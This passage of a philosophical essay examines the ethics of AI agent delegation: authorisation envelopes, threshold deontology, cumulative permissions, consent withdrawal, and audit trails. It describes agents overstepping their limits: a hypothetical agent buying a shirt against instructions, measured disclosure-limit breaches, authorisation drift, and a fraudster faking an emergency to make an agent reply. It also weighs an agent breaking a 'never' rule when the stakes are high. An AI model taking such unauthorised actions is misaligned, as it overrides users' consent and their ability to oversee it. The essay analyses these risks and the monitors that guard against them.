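### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb have worked out a version for AI agents. They call the permitted set a delegation envelope, meaning a range of actions that someone has authorised in advance. An action is inside the envelope only if it passes four tests:

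- Meaning: the action belongs to the task the user set.
- Evidence: the agent relies on sources it may use, and they are recent enough.
- Procedure: the agent uses an approved method.
- Authority: the agent's role allows it to take this action.

In their trip example, the agent may use only airline data less than 15 minutes old, so it could choose a suitable flight and still fail the evidence test by relying on older data. The agent acts without asking inside the envelope and asks at the boundary, for example when a fare is close to the limit. Outside the envelope, it refers the decision to someone with the authority to make it, or does nothing. The traveller has that authority herself, so her agent would contact her in both cases. At the boundary it would ask what her permission covers, and outside the envelope it would ask for a new permission.

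It is often uncertain whether an action passes the tests, so Armesto and Kolb add a version with probabilities. The agent may act if

Pr(the action passes all four tests) ≥ α(R)

R measures how serious the action is, and α is the confidence required, which never falls as R rises. This requirement is stricter than it looks, because an agent that is 99% sure the action passes each of four independent tests is only about 96% sure that it passes all of them. That may be enough for moving a meeting, but probably not for giving up a €900 ticket.

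The act-or-ask formula and the envelope both demand more confidence when more is at stake, but the formula uses the probability that the traveller *wants* the action, while the envelope uses the probability that she *authorised* it. That is why a deontologist can accept the envelope. A consequentialist can accept it as a firm rule for agents that often misjudge their users, but will expect it to give the wrong answer sometimes.

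Armesto and Kolb say that "authorized" means only that an action complies with the rules in force, which may be bad. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

### Sorting the traveller's actions

The traveller's agent might sort its four doubtful actions like this:

| Action | Place in the envelope | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading her mail | Inside for messages about the booking, outside for the rest of the mailbox | Searches for the airline's name and opens only those messages |
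| Moving the meeting | Inside, because the new flight requires it and she can move it back | Moves it and tells her |
| Cancelling the old ticket | At the boundary, because "rebook" may or may not include losing the fare | Holds a seat on the new flight and asks |
| Writing to the client | Outside, because she never let it speak for her | Drafts the note and asks whether to send it |

Moving the meeting is the least certain of these entries, since other people attend it and one of them might be her boss. The envelope doesn't remove such doubts, because somebody still has to apply the tests, and agents are often poor judges of what their users have authorised. The traveller could sort the actions herself beforehand, but the people who wrote permission rules in Yan's study mostly chose "ask", so her envelope might require the agent to ask before nearly every action.

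### Five conditions for legitimate delegation

The envelope deals with actions as the agent takes them. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes five conditions for the whole relationship between a user and an agent: authorisation, bounded scope, intelligible oversight, contestability, and preservation of the user's practical capacities.

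Authorisation means users decide which activities to hand over and can change their minds later. Mateescu doesn't think it can come from default settings or accepting a platform's general terms. Deontology supports this condition most directly, because nobody can waive a claim by leaving a setting alone. Anthropic's switch to auto mode by default looks doubtful by this standard.

Both views support bounded scope, which requires limits, such as a spending cap, proportionate to what the user understands. A deontologist needs these limits to specify what the user consented to, and a consequentialist wants them because they reduce the damage a mistake can do.

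Intelligible oversight lets the user find out what the agent did and on what authority, without having to understand how the model works. Contestability lets her interrupt, revise or reverse its actions. Consequentialists have reason to want both because they help her catch and repair mistakes. Contestability also matters to deontologists because without it the user loses the final say. Their case for oversight is less direct. An agent that keeps to its permission doesn't wrong a user who never opens the log, but a user with no log couldn't complain about a breach or knowingly approve one afterwards.

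The last condition is that delegation shouldn't weaken the user's ability to supervise and judge. The best support for this is Mill's argument that people develop judgement by making choices. The evidence that delegation has this effect is thin. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people that linked frequent use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking, but acknowledges that the survey didn't cover delegation to agents.

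A deontologist may object to this condition because a competent adult is entitled to let a skill lapse. Mateescu suggests periodic reviews and active confirmations, but forcing these on a user who has asked not to be bothered would override her choice. Mateescu's milder wording, that delegation should preserve *opportunities* to stay involved, avoids this problem.

An agent could stay inside its envelope for years and still fail the last three conditions, so the compromise needs them as well.

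### When keeping to the rule would be very costly

Suppose the traveller has told her agent never to write to clients. While she is on a plane without internet access, the agent finds a message from a client who will cancel a €30,000 contract at noon unless someone confirms a delivery date, which is in her calendar. Under the compromise, the agent may not reply, no matter how much she would lose.

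An absolutist accepts this result. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Other deontologists prefer threshold deontology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes this as the view that a prohibition holds until the consequences of obeying it become bad enough, at which point consequentialism applies instead. The threshold is the same for every duty in the simple version, but in the sliding-scale version it rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

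The sliding scale suits delegation better than a fixed threshold. A threshold high enough to rule out torture in all but the most extreme cases would also rule out the reply to the client. An unwanted email is a small wrong, and €30,000 is probably more than enough to justify it.

Critics ask what could justify putting the threshold at one point instead of slightly higher or lower. They also point out strange results just below it. If an agent may break the rule to prevent a loss of €10,000, and the loss is now €9,900, the agent could make the breach permissible by waiting for the loss to grow. The sliding scale may also just be consequentialism with extra weight on the wrongs a person commits herself.

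A user who delegates can largely avoid the problem of arbitrariness by setting the threshold herself. The traveller could say, "Don't write to clients unless you can't reach me and I'd lose more than €10,000." That figure is no more principled than her €600 budget, but it is hers to choose. An agent that writes to a client under those conditions acts within her consent and doesn't have to override it. Threshold deontology is needed only for emergencies she didn't foresee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some deontologists think that a duty that gives way can still call for an apology or compensation. By similar reasoning, an agent that breaches her instructions in such an emergency should report what it did as soon as she lands, and the company shouldn't treat the breach as a feature.

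A consequentialist may be the stricter of the two on this question. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves a real emergency of this kind, and the agent wrongly sees an emergency in ten others. If it broke a "never" rule in all eleven, about 91% of the breaches would be mistakes. A fraudster could also invent an emergency in an email to get the agent to reply. A rule consequentialist might therefore forbid today's agents from ever breaking a "never" rule, but let a human assistant use her judgement.

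### Permitted steps that add up

An owner who tells a friend he may borrow any book on her shelves hasn't agreed to let him take them all. Armesto and Kolb account for this by requiring a sequence of actions to pass its own test as well as the tests for each step. In their example, an employee may draft payment instructions and may approve payments, but the company forbids anyone to do both in one workflow. Conversely, a supervisor's approval of a whole workflow may authorise steps the employee couldn't otherwise take.

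Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, gave AI agents a calendar task in which each disclosure passed its own check, but the user had consented to only a limited total. An agent running Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, and in 20 of 60 when a guard compared each action with the declared purpose. A guard that kept a running total of disclosures prevented every breach of the limit and blocked none of the harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, so the risk depends on the model as well as the guard.

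A running total doesn't catch everything. Suppose an assistant may tell people when its user is free but not why she is busy. It offers one time if she is busy with an ordinary meeting and a different time if she is busy with a confidential interview. Each offer is fine by itself, but her secret affects what other people see. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time can't detect this without also raising false alarms. They then showed such cases to nine AI models, which approved nearly everything when judging step by step. When the models could compare the two runs, eight of them flagged the problem every time. A simpler solution is to give the agent only the free and busy times, so it never learns the reasons.

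*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how agents can also drift beyond their permission without any attacker. A permitted step turns up information that makes an unauthorised one seem like the natural next step. For instance, while looking for the booking, the traveller's agent might read that her client hates last-minute changes, and warning the client would then seem like part of the job.

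Small risks add up too, which complicates the version of the envelope that uses probabilities. A deontologist can't forbid every action that might violate someone's rights, or even driving a friend to the airport would be wrong. The natural alternative is to set a maximum acceptable risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* presents an objection from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. He may shoot a deliberate killer but not someone who is unaware of the danger, and he can't be certain which each skier is. The risk of killing an innocent skier might be acceptable for each shot but too high for both together. The limit would then let him shoot both skiers with two bullets but not with one,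 which would be strange.

The traveller's 40 actions raise the same problem. If each has a 0.9% chance of being unauthorised and the limit is 1%, the agent may take all of them. Yet if the risks are independent, there is about a 30% chance that at least one action is unauthorised. It shouldn't matter whether the agent runs 40 commands or puts them all into one script. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply to Jackson and Smith that the limit should apply separately to each person whose rights are at risk. This helps with the skiers, who are different people, but the traveller's agent still has to add up the risks because they are all risks to her claims.

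Huang favours approving the outcome before the steps, as some software tools already do. The traveller could require that the whole trip cost her no more than €600, including any lost fare, and that the agent contact nobody outside her company. Those limits would apply whatever steps the agent took. Huang also argues that someone who can't formally specify the expected outcome has granted a licence instead of defining a task. That seems too strict, since the traveller can rule out the outcomes she wants to avoid without describing the rest.

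Enforcing such limits requires software that keeps track of earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where the contents of each file came from. When the monitor could block actions, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 6 of 120 runs with hostile content, down from 52. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. In a separate test, the monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its record of those steps.

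### When she changes her mind halfway

Suppose that at action 24 the traveller tells her agent to stop. By then it has asked another company's agent to find a hotel and sent her passport details to a third company. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts and warn that existing systems typically treat consent as a single event. If a user withdraws consent partway through, another agent may still act on it. Even if a booking fails, a restaurant that received the user's address from an agent still has it.

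How much she can still prevent depends on how far each step has gone. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), withdrawing access can block future reads of a data source, but it can't recall information already received. If a purchase request times out, the original payment may have gone through, and trying again could buy a second ticket. The system should therefore keep a record of the request until it can confirm the outcome. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adds that after a permission is cancelled, the system still has to deal with operations it accepted beforehand.

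A withdrawal can also stop too much. *VERA* (2026) proposes that when a user withdraws one link in a chain, every agent whose authority came only through that link should stop, while an agent with authority from another source should continue. If the hotel agent is also working for the traveller's colleague, it should drop the traveller's booking but keep the colleague's.

If the hotel agent never hears that she has changed her mind and books a room an hour later, the moral position is less clear. On Dougherty's principle, the booking falls outside her consent because she has revoked it. Under agency law, the booking is still authorized, because a revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. Both could be right if the fault lies with whoever should have passed the message on. European data protection law assigns that duty. Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's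 *Judgment of the Court in Case C-129/21* (2022), a company that learns of a withdrawal must inform the other companies that supplied or received the data. If several companies rely on the same consent, the person has to contact only one of them. Likewise, the traveller should have to tell only one agent to stop, and that agent should have to inform the others.

The "stop" message may still get lost. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that permissions in high-stakes settings last only as long as the immediate task. If the hotel agent's permission ran out every ten minutes unless her own agent renewed it, losing the message would do much less damage.

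A consequentialist will worry that stopping halfway could be the worst result. If the agent stops after giving up the old ticket but before buying the new one, the traveller has no flight. The agent can prevent this by buying the new ticket first, so that she has at least one ticket whenever it stops.

### Can a payment record show what she wanted?

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) presents a hypothetical case in which a customer tells an AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop's records show an order from the customer's account, the agent company's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All of them may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The shop received a valid access token, which the customer might have approved weeks earlier,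 and the instruction never left the agent company's system.

The article proposes a signed record that links the user's account, the agent and the task, and sets limits that other companies' systems can enforce. For the shirt, the limits might be 15 minutes of searching and no purchase. The customer would approve the limits before the agent started, and each action would be checked against them before it was taken. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. Fortune notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence linking the companies.

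Such a chain would settle the shirt case, because the instruction was clear but didn't reach the shop. It would have helped less in the dispute over Matt Robb's keyboard, which was about what "Allow Always" covered. A record also can't show whether a user read the limits she approved.

The rule must also settle who loses a dispute when the records don't show whether the user gave permission. A deontologist would say that the agent needed permission, so the company has to show that the user gave it. A consequentialist would put the burden on whoever can keep good records most cheaply, which is also the company. But complete records would give a detailed account of the traveller's mail, purchases and movements. Jenkins and colleagues warn that the logs that make agents accountable can become a form of surveillance, and suggest restricting who can see them and how long companies keep them. A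 deontologist would add that the traveller should have a say in the record-keeping.
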